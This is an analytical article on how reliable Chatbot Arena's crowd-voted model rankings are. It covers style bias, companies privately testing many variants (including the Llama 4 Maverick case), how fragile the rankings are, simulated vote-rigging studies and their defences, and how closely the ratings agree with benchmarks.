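About 30% of votes in the 2025 data came after the user had already voted at least once in the same session. In those rounds, both new models continued from the previous winner's answer. Gemini models won less often in these follow-up rounds than in first rounds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet won more often, so the share of people who keep chatting after a vote can change the ratings slightly.

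On an easy prompt, two good models may both give a correct and complete answer, so voters can prefer one only for its style. If such prompts are common, they can outweigh real differences in accuracy. Suppose model B is right and model A is wrong on 10 prompts out of 100, and voters notice five of A's errors and pick B. On the other 95 prompts they vote on style, and A wins 55% of those because it writes more pleasantly. A then wins about 52 of the 100 battles and leads by 16 Elo points, although it's less accurate. If voters had noticed all ten errors, B would have led by about 3 points.

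Scale AI saw a similar pattern when it compared versions of Claude with and without extended thinking, which lets a model reason at length before it replies. The thinking versions did better on difficult prompts. But most prompts on the leaderboard needed no more than high-school or undergraduate knowledge, so the advantage barely affected the overall ranking.

Voters' preference for length and formatting may also help explain why Arena's rankings didn't match the experience of Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Tesla. The Decoder reported in 2025 that he became "a bit suspicious" when a Gemini model led Arena by a wide margin but did worse in his own use. Claude 3.5, one of the best models he had tried for everyday work, ranked much lower, while some small models with "little to no real-world knowledge" ranked near the top. In a passage that Surge AI quotes, Karpathy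 wrote that some teams had ended up with "better LM Arena models" instead of better models overall, possibly ones with a lot of nested lists, bullet points and emoji. This is one person's experience, but it fits the 2024 analysis, where small models fell and Claude rose once length and formatting were controlled for.

### Hard and expert prompts

Arena has responded to the complaint about easy questions mainly by ranking models separately on difficult ones. LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024) lists seven criteria for choosing them, including whether a prompt asks for something specific, needs knowledge of a field, involves several steps and demands technical accuracy. In November 2025 Arena added a stricter category, Arena Expert, which includes only 5.5% of prompts. According to Arena's help page, expert contributors write these prompts, but according to the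 changelog, Arena selects them from ordinary users' prompts for their depth of reasoning and specificity. If the changelog is right, "expert" describes the question more than the person asking it.

The stricter filter can separate models that have similar scores on the main leaderboard. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compared 139 models in December 2025, with style control applied. Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 were nearly tied on general prompts, at 1,460 and 1,465. On expert prompts they scored 1,545 and 1,440, a 105-point gap that gives Claude an expected win rate of 65%. The general scores alone would have been almost no help to a buyer choosing between the two for technical work.

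Ability probably accounts for part of the difference. Models that reason before answering gained a median of 15 points on expert prompts relative to general ones, while the rest lost a median of 9. But Opus 4.5 gained 85 points without extended thinking and only about 52 with it, so more reasoning can't explain all of the difference. People who write expert prompts may also like a different kind of answer. They are more likely to know the subject, though they still have to spot an answer's mistakes themselves.

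The filter also makes the ratings less precise. By the rough formula for confidence intervals, a model with 20,000 votes has an interval of about ±5 points. If 5.5% of those votes are on expert prompts, its expert rating has an interval of about ±20 points, which is precise enough to detect a gap of 105 points but not a gap of 10.

### The case for preference

Arena defends rewarding style, arguing that communicating well is essential in a chat product and that formatting and prose therefore belong in the evaluation. It worries more that a polished answer can hide errors, but it would rather measure the errors directly than treat style as a sign of them. Arena also says that evaluations should reflect real-world diversity and lived experience, "not just expert opinion". When critics objected that companies were tuning models for its voters, it replied that helping models suit millions of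 people's preferences is a good thing. Arena's business depends on those preferences, but the argument has some merit, because a company selling a chat assistant has good reason to care whether most people find its answers clearer and more useful than a competitor's.

The argument is strongest for requests such as writing a birthday speech, softening an email or explaining a poem, where the user can see everything that matters and no expert could overrule them. It is much weaker for questions about medicine or tax, where the user may not learn for months, if ever, that the answer they liked was wrong.

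## Testing many variants and publishing one

Companies can test unreleased models on Arena to learn which answers its voters like. These private variants appear in ordinary battles under code names such as "gremlin" or "raspberry". Once a variant has enough votes, Arena tells its maker the result and takes the model off the site. The public leaderboard shows a score only if the company releases that model. In its FAQ, Arena argues that companies test many versions anyway, and that testing them on the site lets the public influence which ones go forward.

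*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed case against this practice. The study used records of about 2 million battles and examined 243 models from 42 providers. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, whose own models compete on Arena. They began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in far fewer battles than its commercial rivals.

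### Counting the private variants

Arena's public data leaves out private battles, so the researchers collected 5,864 battles from the site between January and March 2025. In each one they asked the anonymous models who they were. A reply such as "Llama, trained by Meta" identified the maker. They traced 64 private variants to ten providers and found 14 more that they couldn't trace. Meta had 27 on the main board shortly before it released Llama 4, and 16 more on the board for models that read images. Google had ten, Amazon had seven, and university laboratories had none.

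These counts are approximate, because models' answers about their own origin can be wrong. Several of Arena's own experimental models, for example, gave answers that identified them as ChatGPT. The three months also ended just before Meta's launch, so Meta's lead in these counts may be larger than usual.

Singh and colleagues called this an undisclosed policy that favoured a few large companies. Arena replied that it had published its rules in March 2024 and that any provider could submit as many variants as the system could handle. Arena said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. Singh and colleagues counted six, and said Cohere had never tested privately before their study. Arena also promised to state explicitly that every provider may test several variants, which suggests that this wasn't clear from the published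 rules.

### Luck and real improvement

If a company tests many variants and keeps the one with the highest rating, that variant may have come first because it is better than the others, because of luck, or both, but only the luck makes its rating wrong.

Suppose a company tests 50 equally good variants, and each has 3,000 battles, without ties, against opponents of the same strength. The rough formula for confidence intervals, ±680/√n, gives each rating a 95% interval of about ±12.4 points, so the standard error is about 6.3 points. The highest of 50 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. The highest-rated variant will therefore have a rating about 14 points too high on average, although it's no better than the others.

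The two sides largely agree about how many points luck adds. Arena's own simulation of this case gave about 11. Singh and colleagues got 17.7 in an appendix, using an approximation that is too high for 50 variants. Ties could explain why Arena's figure is below 14, because a tie adds less random variation than a win or a loss. If a third of the battles were ties, the expected error would be about 12 points.

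The early error affects the score less as new votes come in, because after release luck is as likely to lower the score as to raise it. The table assumes that Arena keeps the 3,000 test votes and gives every vote equal weight.

| Equal variants tested | Expected error at release | After 3,000 new votes | After 27,000 new votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 points | 2 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 10 points | 5 | 1.0 |
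| 27 | 13 points | 6 | 1.3 |
| 50 | 14 points | 7 | 1.4 |

If Arena discarded the test votes and used only new ones, this error would disappear at once, as Hays and colleagues point out.

Even if nobody tests in private, luck tends to inflate the top score on any leaderboard, because the model in first place is more likely than most to have been lucky. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) calls this the winner's curse and advises developers to claim a record only when their lead is larger than the expected inflation. Halving that inflation takes about four times as many tasks.

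Real differences between variants can raise the best score much more than luck can. In their main simulation, Singh and colleagues gave the variants different true strengths, with an average rating of 1,200. They report the increase in the best score inconsistently, as about 50 points from testing 20 variants in the main text and about 100 points from testing 10 in a summary. These gains would require the variants' scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 and 65 points, respectively. With 3,000 votes per variant, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of only 6 points.

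This is why the paper's simulation and Arena's reply differ so much. Arena simulated identical variants, so its 11-point gain is all luck. Most of the gain in the paper's simulation comes from finding a variant that voters really do prefer. In its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objects that the paper's simulation combines luck and real differences, and that the result depends on an arbitrary choice of spread among the variants. Arena adds that one purpose of a benchmark is to help a company find its best model.

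Suppose the true strengths of 50 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each variant gets 3,000 votes. The winner's rating will be about 47 points above the average variant's true strength. About 43 of those points reflect real strength and 4 are luck. New votes will remove only the 4 points of luck. Luck adds less here than the 14 points it adds when the variants are identical, because a variant that is really better needs less luck to win.

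Arena is therefore right that the published rating can accurately record what voters prefer. But the company chose this variant because voters preferred it, so the rating may exaggerate how good the model is at other things. If popularity and factual accuracy correlated at 0.3 among the variants, a winner 2.25 standard deviations above average in popularity would be only about 0.7 standard deviations above average in accuracy.

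Testing many variants can also reverse the ranking of two companies. Singh and colleagues simulated a company whose models were weaker on average than a rival's but which ranked higher because it chose the best of several variants, while the rival submitted only one. The published model was stronger than the rival's, but its lead mainly reflected how many variants the company had to choose from. Arena doesn't publish how many variants a company tested, so readers can't adjust for this.

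### Copies of the same model

Singh and colleagues also used the real site to test how much luck affects a model's score. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model, without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them.

Arena replied that the difference was ordinary noise because the confidence intervals overlapped. Arena was right about the noise, since each score had a margin of about ±21 points, and two identical models with such margins would differ by about 12 points on average. But a company that could publish only the higher-scoring copy would still have gained several places. The researchers also tested two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had done well in Cohere's internal tests. They scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between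 them. That gap is slightly more than two standard errors, so some of it probably reflects a real difference between the versions.

A company could also gain from luck without private testing by openly listing several copies of one model. Hays and colleagues call this the "lottery ticket" effect, because each copy collects its own votes and has its own chance of being lucky. If ten companies each list one equally good model, each company has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them lists five copies instead, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or about 36%.

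One simulation of new Arena votes treated the site's ratings from 1 January 2026 as the models' true strengths. On the coding, expert and multi-turn rankings, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair of models, entering one extra copy moved some models up by about eight places on average. The gains were much smaller on the main text ranking, which had more votes per pair. Models at the very top gained little on any ranking, partly because they had few places left to climb. A small lead in a specialised category therefore deserves more suspicion than the same lead on the main text ranking.

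Hays and colleagues propose a remedy called You-Rank-We-Rank. Each company ranks its own models, and no model can score higher than one its maker ranked above it. Suppose Cohere had listed both copies of Aya-Vision-8B and ranked the one that scored 1,052 first. The other copy's score would have dropped from 1,069 to 1,052. If Cohere had ranked the luckier copy first, that copy would have kept its 1,069. Either way, the company's best score is that of the copy it ranked first, so the extra copy doesn't help.

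In their simulations, this removed nearly all the gain from releasing copies. It also made the rankings more accurate, unless companies were very bad at ranking their own models. A company could still release copies one at a time and rank each new one first until one scored high by luck. Arena's published policy doesn't ask companies to rank their models.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In the best-known case of private testing, the problem was that the model with the published score differed from the one people could download. In April 2025, Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick with an Arena rating of 1,417, which put it in second place. The announcement attributed the score to an "experimental chat version". When Arena added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, it ranked 32nd.

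Arena said Meta should have made clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta's interpretation of Arena's policy didn't match what Arena expected from companies (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles so that people could see which answers had won, and said it would update its policies.

Luck can't explain much of the difference, because choosing the best of Meta's 27 private variants would have added only about 13 points on average if all of them had been equally good. The rating was probably a fairly accurate measure of the experimental version, so more votes wouldn't have corrected it. Arena's later adjustment for tone and emojis lowered that version's rating, so voters had apparently rewarded its style as well as its content.

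The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes a provider that tested 27 variants "before making one model public at the second position". Maverick's published score came from a different model than the one people could download. Readers should therefore check that the model in a company's announcement has exactly the same name and version as the one on the leaderboard.

### Training on Arena's data

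Private testing also gives companies data. A company that runs its own model sees every prompt that Arena's users send to it and can use those prompts in training. When Singh and colleagues increased the number of Cohere's variants from one to three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. If another firm hosts a model, its maker may not see the prompts directly, but at the time it could ask Arena for 20% of the data from the model's battles.

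Singh and colleagues estimated each provider's share of the data from the number of battles its models appeared in. OpenAI had 20.4% and Google 19.2%. Another 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download but whose licences set conditions, had 29.7% combined, and 41 models with fully open licences had 8.9%. Arena objected to a similar figure, 8.8%, because it left out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma. Arena's total for open models was 40.9%, close to the 38.6% for the paper's two groups combined, so the two sides mostly disagree about which models to call open.

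Arena also didn't show all models equally often. On 28 February 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 preview appeared in 34 of the 100 battles that the researchers collected. No model from the non-profit laboratory Allen AI appeared in more than 3.5% of the battles on any day. The paper compares each provider's highest daily rate, which favours providers with more models and more chances of an unusually high rate, but that alone can't explain a tenfold difference. Arena replied that it showed the best models more often, whichever company made them, to improve the site for users.

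A company can use old prompts to prepare for future battles, because users often repeat them. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. To see how much Arena's data could help, they trained three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model. Each version got the same amount of training but a different share of examples from Arena.

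They tested the three versions on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from Arena, with Llama 3.1 8B as the opponent and GPT-4o as the judge. They also used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

After training on Arena's prompts, the model's win rate on ArenaHard more than doubled, a relative gain of 112%, while its MMLU score fell slightly. Arena correctly replied that this doesn't show a 112% gain on Arena itself, because ArenaHard has fixed prompts and no human voters. ArenaHard's ranking of models has a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but models trained on Arena's prompts might not gain as much with human voters.

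The MMLU result is also weak evidence that the gains were useless elsewhere, because practice with real users' questions could make a model better at answering them without raising its score on a multiple-choice exam. The experiment shows that a company can greatly improve its results on Arena-style prompts without improving on a standard knowledge test.

In *Leaderboard Incentives*, Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) explain why companies might keep training for a leaderboard even when it doesn't make their models more capable. In their analysis, which covers benchmarks with fixed tasks, each developer can pay for extra training on a benchmark's type of task and is rewarded only for its rank. The developers' training choices can be stable only if, for every pair of models next to each other in the ranking, overtaking costs at least as much as the higher place is worth.

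Suppose model A is slightly more capable than model B, but B's developer can cheaply overtake it with extra training. B takes the lead, and A's developer then pays for extra training to get it back. B's developer can't keep up, so it stops paying, and A's developer stops too because it no longer needs the extra training. B's developer can then cheaply overtake A again. No pair of choices is stable, and the order at any moment may depend on who trained most recently. Chen and colleagues also prove that if the competition does settle, the models end up in order of real capability and nobody does extra training.

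Their remedy is to give every model the same training on the benchmark's tasks before testing it. They tried this with five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model on Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. Without the shared training, one model needed only 18 extra training steps to overtake another. After 3,000 shared steps, it would have needed at least 384,668 more. That figure is extrapolated far beyond the 3,000 steps they ran, but the shared training clearly made overtaking harder.

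This would be hard to do on Arena. Companies would have to let Arena train their private models, and the shared training would teach every model to please voters. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) finds that a shared leaderboard can also lead competing developers to invest in the same capabilities.

### When models stop competing

Arena can't keep every old model in its battles, but removing models can affect the ratings. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing by spring 2025, and described them as silently removed. Arena officially listed only 47 of the 243 as retired. Because 205 and 47 add up to 252, at least nine of the 205 must have been officially retired, so at most 196 were removed silently. About 88% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open ones had been officially retired or had become inactive, compared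 with 80% of proprietary models.

A removed model's rating is based on the prompts users sent before its removal, and the mix of prompts changes over time. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model that is unusually good in Russian or Chinese would have missed much of the benefit of that increase if Arena had removed it early.

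Removing a model can also change the ratings of those that remain. Singh and colleagues simulated four models and two kinds of task. Model D lost 90% of its battles against model B on one task but won 80% on the other. When the second task became more common, removing D halfway through changed the order of the four models. The real shift in prompts was probably much smaller, so the simulation shows that the problem can occur, but not how much it changed Arena's ratings.

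Removing models could in theory split the rest into groups with no matches between them and no shared opponents. The Bradley-Terry fit then couldn't compare models from different groups. The paper demonstrates this in a simulation but gives no evidence that it has happened on Arena.

### Arena's present rules

Singh and colleagues recommended five changes. Arena's current policy adopts one of them in full.

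| Recommendation | Arena's current policy |
|---|---|
| Publish the scores of all private variants | Only the maker sees the scores of unreleased variants |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time per provider | Companies may test several, with no stated limit except what the system can handle |
| Remove equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and fully open models | No quotas; reasons for removal include a newer version or cheaper and better rivals |
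| Choose pairs of models so as to reduce uncertainty fastest | Usually equal chances for public models, with adjustments for accuracy and users' experience |
| List all removed models | A public list of models retired from battles |

A company can withdraw an unreleased model from testing at any point, but it can't stop the testing of a public one. Every battle must include at least one public model, and up to 80% of battles may also include a private variant. Arena shares conversations from private tests with the companies to help them improve their models. Its earlier rules, in LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, limited the sample of votes a company received to 20%, but the current policy states no limit.

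Some of Arena's rules now address what happened with Maverick. Arena can list a model shortly before its official release, but the company must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model within two weeks. If the released model is different, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until it can retest it. All listed models must stay available for at least 30 days.

A company can also change how a model behaves without changing the model itself, by giving it standing instructions called a system prompt. Under the 30 April 2026 version of its policy, Arena let companies choose a system prompt for tests of public models. The current version no longer mentions this but doesn't forbid it.

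If a model collected votes before its release, Arena marks its score as preliminary until it has enough new votes. In its 2025 reply, Arena proposed doing this only for companies that tested more than ten models in parallel, and removing the label after 2,000 new votes. Arena now applies the rule to every model tested in private but doesn't specify how many new votes are enough. If the number is still 2,000 and Arena keeps 3,000 votes from the private test, a model chosen from 50 equally good variants would be rated about 9 points too high when the label is removed.

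## How easily a ranking can be moved

Choosing the best of many variants can raise a model's rating by ten points or more. When models have nearly equal ratings, much smaller changes can alter their order, and sometimes a few votes are enough. This makes a ranking fragile even if every voter is honest, and a dishonest voter can exploit this.

### First place can depend on two votes

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for very small sets of votes whose removal would change the top of a ranking. They estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, since testing every combination of votes would take far too long. They then removed the most influential votes and fitted the ratings again to check the result. In a public set of 57,477 Arena votes on 64 models, removing two votes made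 two versions of GPT-4 swap first and second place. In each of those votes, a version of GPT-4 had lost to a model ranked far below it, 43rd in one case and 45th in the other.

The models in that set averaged about 1,800 battles each. With that many, removing two surprising losses raises a rating by roughly a point or less, so the two versions of GPT-4 must have been almost tied already.

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, also tested reversing and adding votes. On the same Arena data, reversing three votes or adding nine changed the leader. The table compares the two studies on five sets of results, one from professional basketball.

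| Data | Votes or games | Removals that changed first place (Huang) | Removals (Oyarhoseini) | Reversals (Oyarhoseini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 24 | 15 |
| Vision Arena (images) | about 29,800 | 28 | 50 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena (web pages) | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 |
| MT-bench (expert judges) | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 |

Neither method is certain to find the smallest set, so the true minimum may be lower than any of these numbers. That probably explains the tenfold difference in the WebDev Arena results.

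MT-bench's ranking was the hardest of the five to change, since replacing its top model meant removing almost 3% of the votes. Huang and colleagues suggest this may be because MT-bench uses expert judges and 80 carefully designed questions. But it also compares only six models, and the top two of six are less likely to be nearly tied than the top two of 64.

All these figures describe the worst case. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues changed 30 Arena votes at random, the overall order barely moved. In their stricter test, the lower model had to overtake the higher one by enough that their confidence intervals no longer overlapped, which took about 13 times as many changes on average.

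Removing a whole model has a larger effect. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues took out the most influential model in the Arena data, 28 others moved in the ranking, by up to ten places. That model had appeared in 6.2% of the battles, so some of the movement may come from having fewer votes. Fleisig and colleagues checked for this in another set of Arena data by removing the same number of battles at random. For 38% of models, the presence or absence of one other model made a bigger difference than the random removals.

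Careless voters can change the order too. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) replaced 10% of the votes in a public Arena dataset with random ones and followed three models. One rose five places, one fell five and one didn't move. Random votes pull every win rate toward 50%, so a 60% win rate becomes 59%, which shrinks a 70-point lead to 63. This doesn't favour any model, so most of the changes in order probably come from chance among models with similar ratings.

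Nobody knows how many of Arena's voters are careless, and careless votes are hard to identify because careful people also disagree. Zhao and colleagues gave four committed computer science students clear guidelines and unlimited time to rate answers to open-ended questions, and still found very little agreement among them.

### Three ways to cheat

Fleisig and colleagues simulated manipulation using about 100,000 public Arena votes covering 55 models. They tried three methods, then combined two of them.

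| Method | Most that they added | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic votes | 10,000 votes | 20 places |
| Chosen prompts | 10,000 battles | 15 places |
| Copies of other models | 10 copies | 15 places |
| Copies and chosen prompts together | 10 copies and 10,000 battles | 45 places |

Strategic voting means voting to help a favoured model regardless of which answer is better. The favoured model appears in only a small share of battles, but votes in battles between other models can help it too. If a rival just above it loses to a third model, the rival's rating falls. With up to 10,000 such votes, 23 of the 55 models rose more than ten places. Many could rise two or three places with fewer than 2,000.

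These results assume that the voter knows which models wrote the answers, but Arena hides the names. Fleisig and colleagues' best guesses at which model wrote an answer were right more than 80% of the time for most of the open-weight models they tested. For three OpenAI models, the figure was only 40% to 50%, compared with 25% for random guessing. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), a team from Google and four universities used simple word counts to recognise a chosen model's answers with more than 95% accuracy. Hiding the names therefore protects against ordinary bias much better than against deliberate manipulation.

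Someone can raise a model's rank by choosing which prompts to ask, even if they vote honestly and don't know which models are answering. A model with a middling rating may be unusually good in one language or subject, so asking many questions of that kind gives it more battles it's likely to win. In the simulation, extra Hungarian prompts raised Reka Core from 33rd place to 18th. Choosing prompts by type of task, such as mathematics or creative work, raised models by up to 14 places.

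The simulated gains from prompts are probably too large. Fleisig and colleagues simulated them by adding copies of existing battles, and a language needed only 20 battles to qualify. A model could therefore look strong in a language because of a few lucky wins, which the copies would then repeat. Consistent with this, models whose best language had few battles tended to rise more.

Adding copies of one model can raise another model's rank because the order of two models can depend on a third. The most useful model to copy is one that usually loses to the favoured model but often beats that model's closest rival. Most models gained only one to seven places from ten copies, but one went from 19th to 4th.

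Adding copies of a model would be harder to do in secret than casting votes. Arena sets no fixed limit on variants, but someone would have to get ten nearly identical models onto the public leaderboard and keep them there while they collected votes, which would give Arena's staff many chances to notice. The 45-place rise also required copies, and it was exceptional. Only nine models rose more than ten places when the two methods were combined.

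How far a model could rise depended heavily on how many models were rated up to 50 points above it, which was the best predictor for both strategic votes and copies. A small gain in points moves a model past many others when their ratings are close. At the top of Arena's leaderboard, only about 56 points have separated first place from 20th. Models in second to fourth place were harder to move in the simulation, partly because they had more battles.

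### How many votes it would take on the real site

Fleisig and colleagues simulated manipulation rather than trying it on the live site. They found that the number of manipulated votes needed to move a model grows roughly in proportion to the total number of votes. Arena's text board has more than five million votes, about 50 times as many as their dataset. If the pattern holds at that size, a rise of two or three places that took 2,000 votes in the simulation would take about 100,000 on the text board. But they tested the pattern only on datasets from a quarter to twice the size of the original, and they made the larger ones by reusing battles. Their results apply more directly to Arena's code and search boards, which are closer in size to the dataset they studied.

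For a new model, the number of votes it has received may matter more than the total on the board. A small lead is easiest to fake soon after release, when the model has few votes. Suppose a model has 3,000 votes and has won half its battles against opponents of equal strength. Adding 100 wins from dishonest votes would raise its rating by about 11 points. If it had 30,000 votes, the same 100 wins would add about 1 point.

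Two studies from 2025 used a larger set of about 1.7 million historical votes. The Google and university team estimated that moving a model from fifth place to first would take 3,127 dishonest votes. Their simulated attacker voted only after recognising the favoured model, so it would have had to send about 206,000 prompts to cast that many votes.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that 20,000 rigged votes raised models about ten places on average when the attacker voted on every pair of models, compared with four when the attacker voted only in the favoured model's own battles. Those votes were about 1.2% of the total, far less than the 10% that Fleisig and colleagues allowed. However, the gains in places aren't directly comparable, because Min and Pang's ranking had 129 models and Fleisig's had 55.

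### What defences achieve

Some defences work by making an attack expensive. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* estimates that attacking an undefended site would cost about $440, mainly to train a program that recognises the favoured model. Arena has always had some protection, so that price never applied to it. If Arena accepted only new prompts, each attempt would cost about $2.20 more. At that rate, the 206,000 prompts in the fifth-to-first example would cost about $450,000. A company with billions of dollars at stake could afford this, but most individuals could not.

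The team developed its defences with Arena, which already used bot detection, limits on activity and checks for malicious users, and was adding logins and more tests to tell people from bots. These measures make it harder for one person to cast thousands of votes, but they are less effective against a large group of real people who each cast a few.

Min and colleagues measured three ways of catching rigged votes:

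- Suspending people who gave the same response many times in a row removed about 80% of the gain from one crude strategy. Varying the responses avoids this check.
- Comparing each person's votes with normal voting patterns caught some strategies. When the simulated attacker mixed in ordinary votes, detection fell to 20%, while the gain in rank shrank by less than 15%.
- Discarding votes that contradicted past win rates cut the gain from about ten places to six or seven at the strictest setting.

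The third method would also distort a ranking that no one had manipulated. At its strictest setting, it discards any new vote against a model if past results give that model more than a 70% chance of winning. A model with a 71% chance would then win every new battle that counted, and its lead would grow without justification.

To counter added copies, Fleisig and colleagues changed the fit so that wins by stronger models count for more. Beating many weak copies then helps a model less. At the setting they preferred, the largest rise from copies fell from 15 places to 8, but the average of each model's best possible rise went up slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81. A stronger version of the same change raised that average to 4.39. The new fit also changes the order of models when nobody is cheating, though at the preferred setting its ranking stayed close to the standard one, with a rank correlation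 of 0.946.

They suggest countering chosen prompts by grouping similar questions and giving each group equal weight, so that a large number of Hungarian questions would count no more than the usual few. They also describe a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which each additional similar battle adds less to a rating, but they present it only as theory and give no test results.

### Evidence of manipulation on the live site

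The simulations show that someone with enough votes, prompts or models could move a ranking. There is much less evidence that anyone has done so on the real leaderboard.

In the clearest live test, on 13 October 2024, Zhao and colleagues used a program to send 100 prompts to Arena and submit votes, getting past its bot checks. They voted for a tie every time to avoid distorting the data. The test showed that Arena accepted automated votes at that time, but not that such votes would affect the ratings, because Arena can discard votes after accepting them.

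Arena said in a note published with the January 2025 study that it wasn't aware of any attempts to manipulate its leaderboard. An anonymous internet user has made an unconfirmed claim to have rigged Arena votes to win bets on the ranking. Arena replied that its defences filter out such votes.

Companies have a motive to manipulate the rankings because a high rank brings publicity. Money is also at stake, since the betting sites Kalshi and Polymarket use Arena's text leaderboard to settle bets for December 2026, according to DeFi Rate. Singh and colleagues also warned that telling companies when their private tests start, and under which code names, could make manipulation easier, though they didn't investigate whether any company had taken advantage of this.

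A lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that rankings haven't been manipulated, because careful manipulation is hard to detect from outside. Someone who floods the site with prompts that favour one model can vote honestly every time, so no single vote looks wrong. Finding such a campaign would probably require records of who cast which votes and when, but Arena publishes only a fraction of its data.

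## How far ratings agree with task tests

Even an unmanipulated ranking reflects only which answers people preferred. To check whether it also predicts success on tests with right answers, researchers can rank the same models both ways and measure how closely the two orders match. Agreement ranges from near-perfect to none, depending on the test and on how much the models differ.

### Correlation studies

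The best-known early figure, ArenaHard's 98.6% correlation with Arena, is weak evidence that Arena ratings agree with tests that have right answers, because ArenaHard uses Arena's own prompts and a language model judges the answers. To build it, LMSYS (2024) sorted 200,000 Arena prompts into more than 4,000 topics and selected high-quality prompts from across those topics.

More recent work with AI judges has found much weaker agreement. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026), researchers had a language model compare each model's answers with those of one fixed opponent, called an anchor. They repeated this with different anchors and compared each resulting ranking with Arena's text leaderboard. Kendall's tau, a correlation based on pairs of models, averaged 0.48, which means the judge and Arena's voters agreed on the better model in 74% of pairs. Guessing would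 give 50%. Agreement was weak even with a good anchor. With Gemma 3 27B as the anchor, the ranking almost matched the one from comparing every pair of models directly (0.957), but its tau with Arena was only 0.514.

Some tests with checkable answers agree more closely with ratings. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) compared 13 models' Arena ratings with their results on a range of tasks. The rank correlation was about 0.97 for HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from different Wikipedia articles. This was the highest figure for any task, so luck probably helped, and a reader couldn't have known in advance which task to choose. The researchers also reduced the tasks to eight underlying skills. The average of the eight tracked Arena's ratings, but some skills tracked them less closely than others, and models with similar ratings could have quite different strengths. The researchers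 think this is because Arena's prompts rarely call for some of the skills, not because voters fail to notice them.

Agreement also depends on whether the test and the voters use the same language. For *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), researchers ran their own voting site in Basque. Average scores on Basque tests had a rank correlation above 0.80 with the votes, and tests written in Basque matched the votes more closely than tests translated from English. Spanish tests had no correlation with the votes on average. Some Spanish and English tests had large negative correlations because models that improved in Basque tended to get worse in other languages. *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.86 between Estonian annotators' preferences and a test made of exam questions. Neither study used Arena's votes, but both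 suggest that votes and tests agree well when they measure much the same thing.

*RSI Arena* (2026), the most recent study, collected 795 votes on ten models that AI agents had trained. Overall progress on benchmarks had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the human ratings, or 0.72 with style control, but the correlations for individual benchmarks varied widely.

| Test | What it involves | Correlation with human ratings |
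|---|---|---|
| WildBench | Chat answers, with an AI judge | 0.95 |
| ArenaHard | Chat answers, with an AI judge | 0.85 |
| SciCode | Programming for scientific research | 0.82 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 0.77 |
| BBEH | Difficult reasoning problems | 0.75 |
| AIME 2026 | Competition mathematics | 0.10 |
| HMMT | Competition mathematics | −0.30 |

With ten models, chance can easily produce a correlation of up to about 0.65 in either direction, so the mathematics results are consistent with no relation. The overall correlation of 0.73 is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.9 by the usual approximation.

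Answer length helps explain why some test results and votes differ. The longer answer won 72% of decided votes in *RSI Arena*, and the three lowest-rated models often gave short answers. A model can do better on a mathematics test by reasoning for longer before it gives a short final answer, but it may lose votes because that answer is short.

### Why agreement can vanish among the best models

The ten models in *RSI Arena* spanned 208 rating points after style control, while the top ten on Arena's text board spanned only 26 on 22 November 2026. A correlation found over a wide range may not hold over a narrow one, as this invented example shows.

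| Model | Arena rating | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,500 | 82% |
| B | 1,495 | 78% |
| C | 1,490 | 84% |
| D | 1,485 | 80% |
| E | 1,400 | 65% |
| F | 1,300 | 50% |
| G | 1,200 | 38% |
| H | 1,100 | 25% |

The rank correlation between ratings and test scores is 0.88 across all eight models but zero among the top four. The high overall figure comes from easy comparisons, such as A against H, which don't help a buyer choose between A and C.

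Statisticians call this restriction of range, and a standard formula gives its size:

r among the leaders = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

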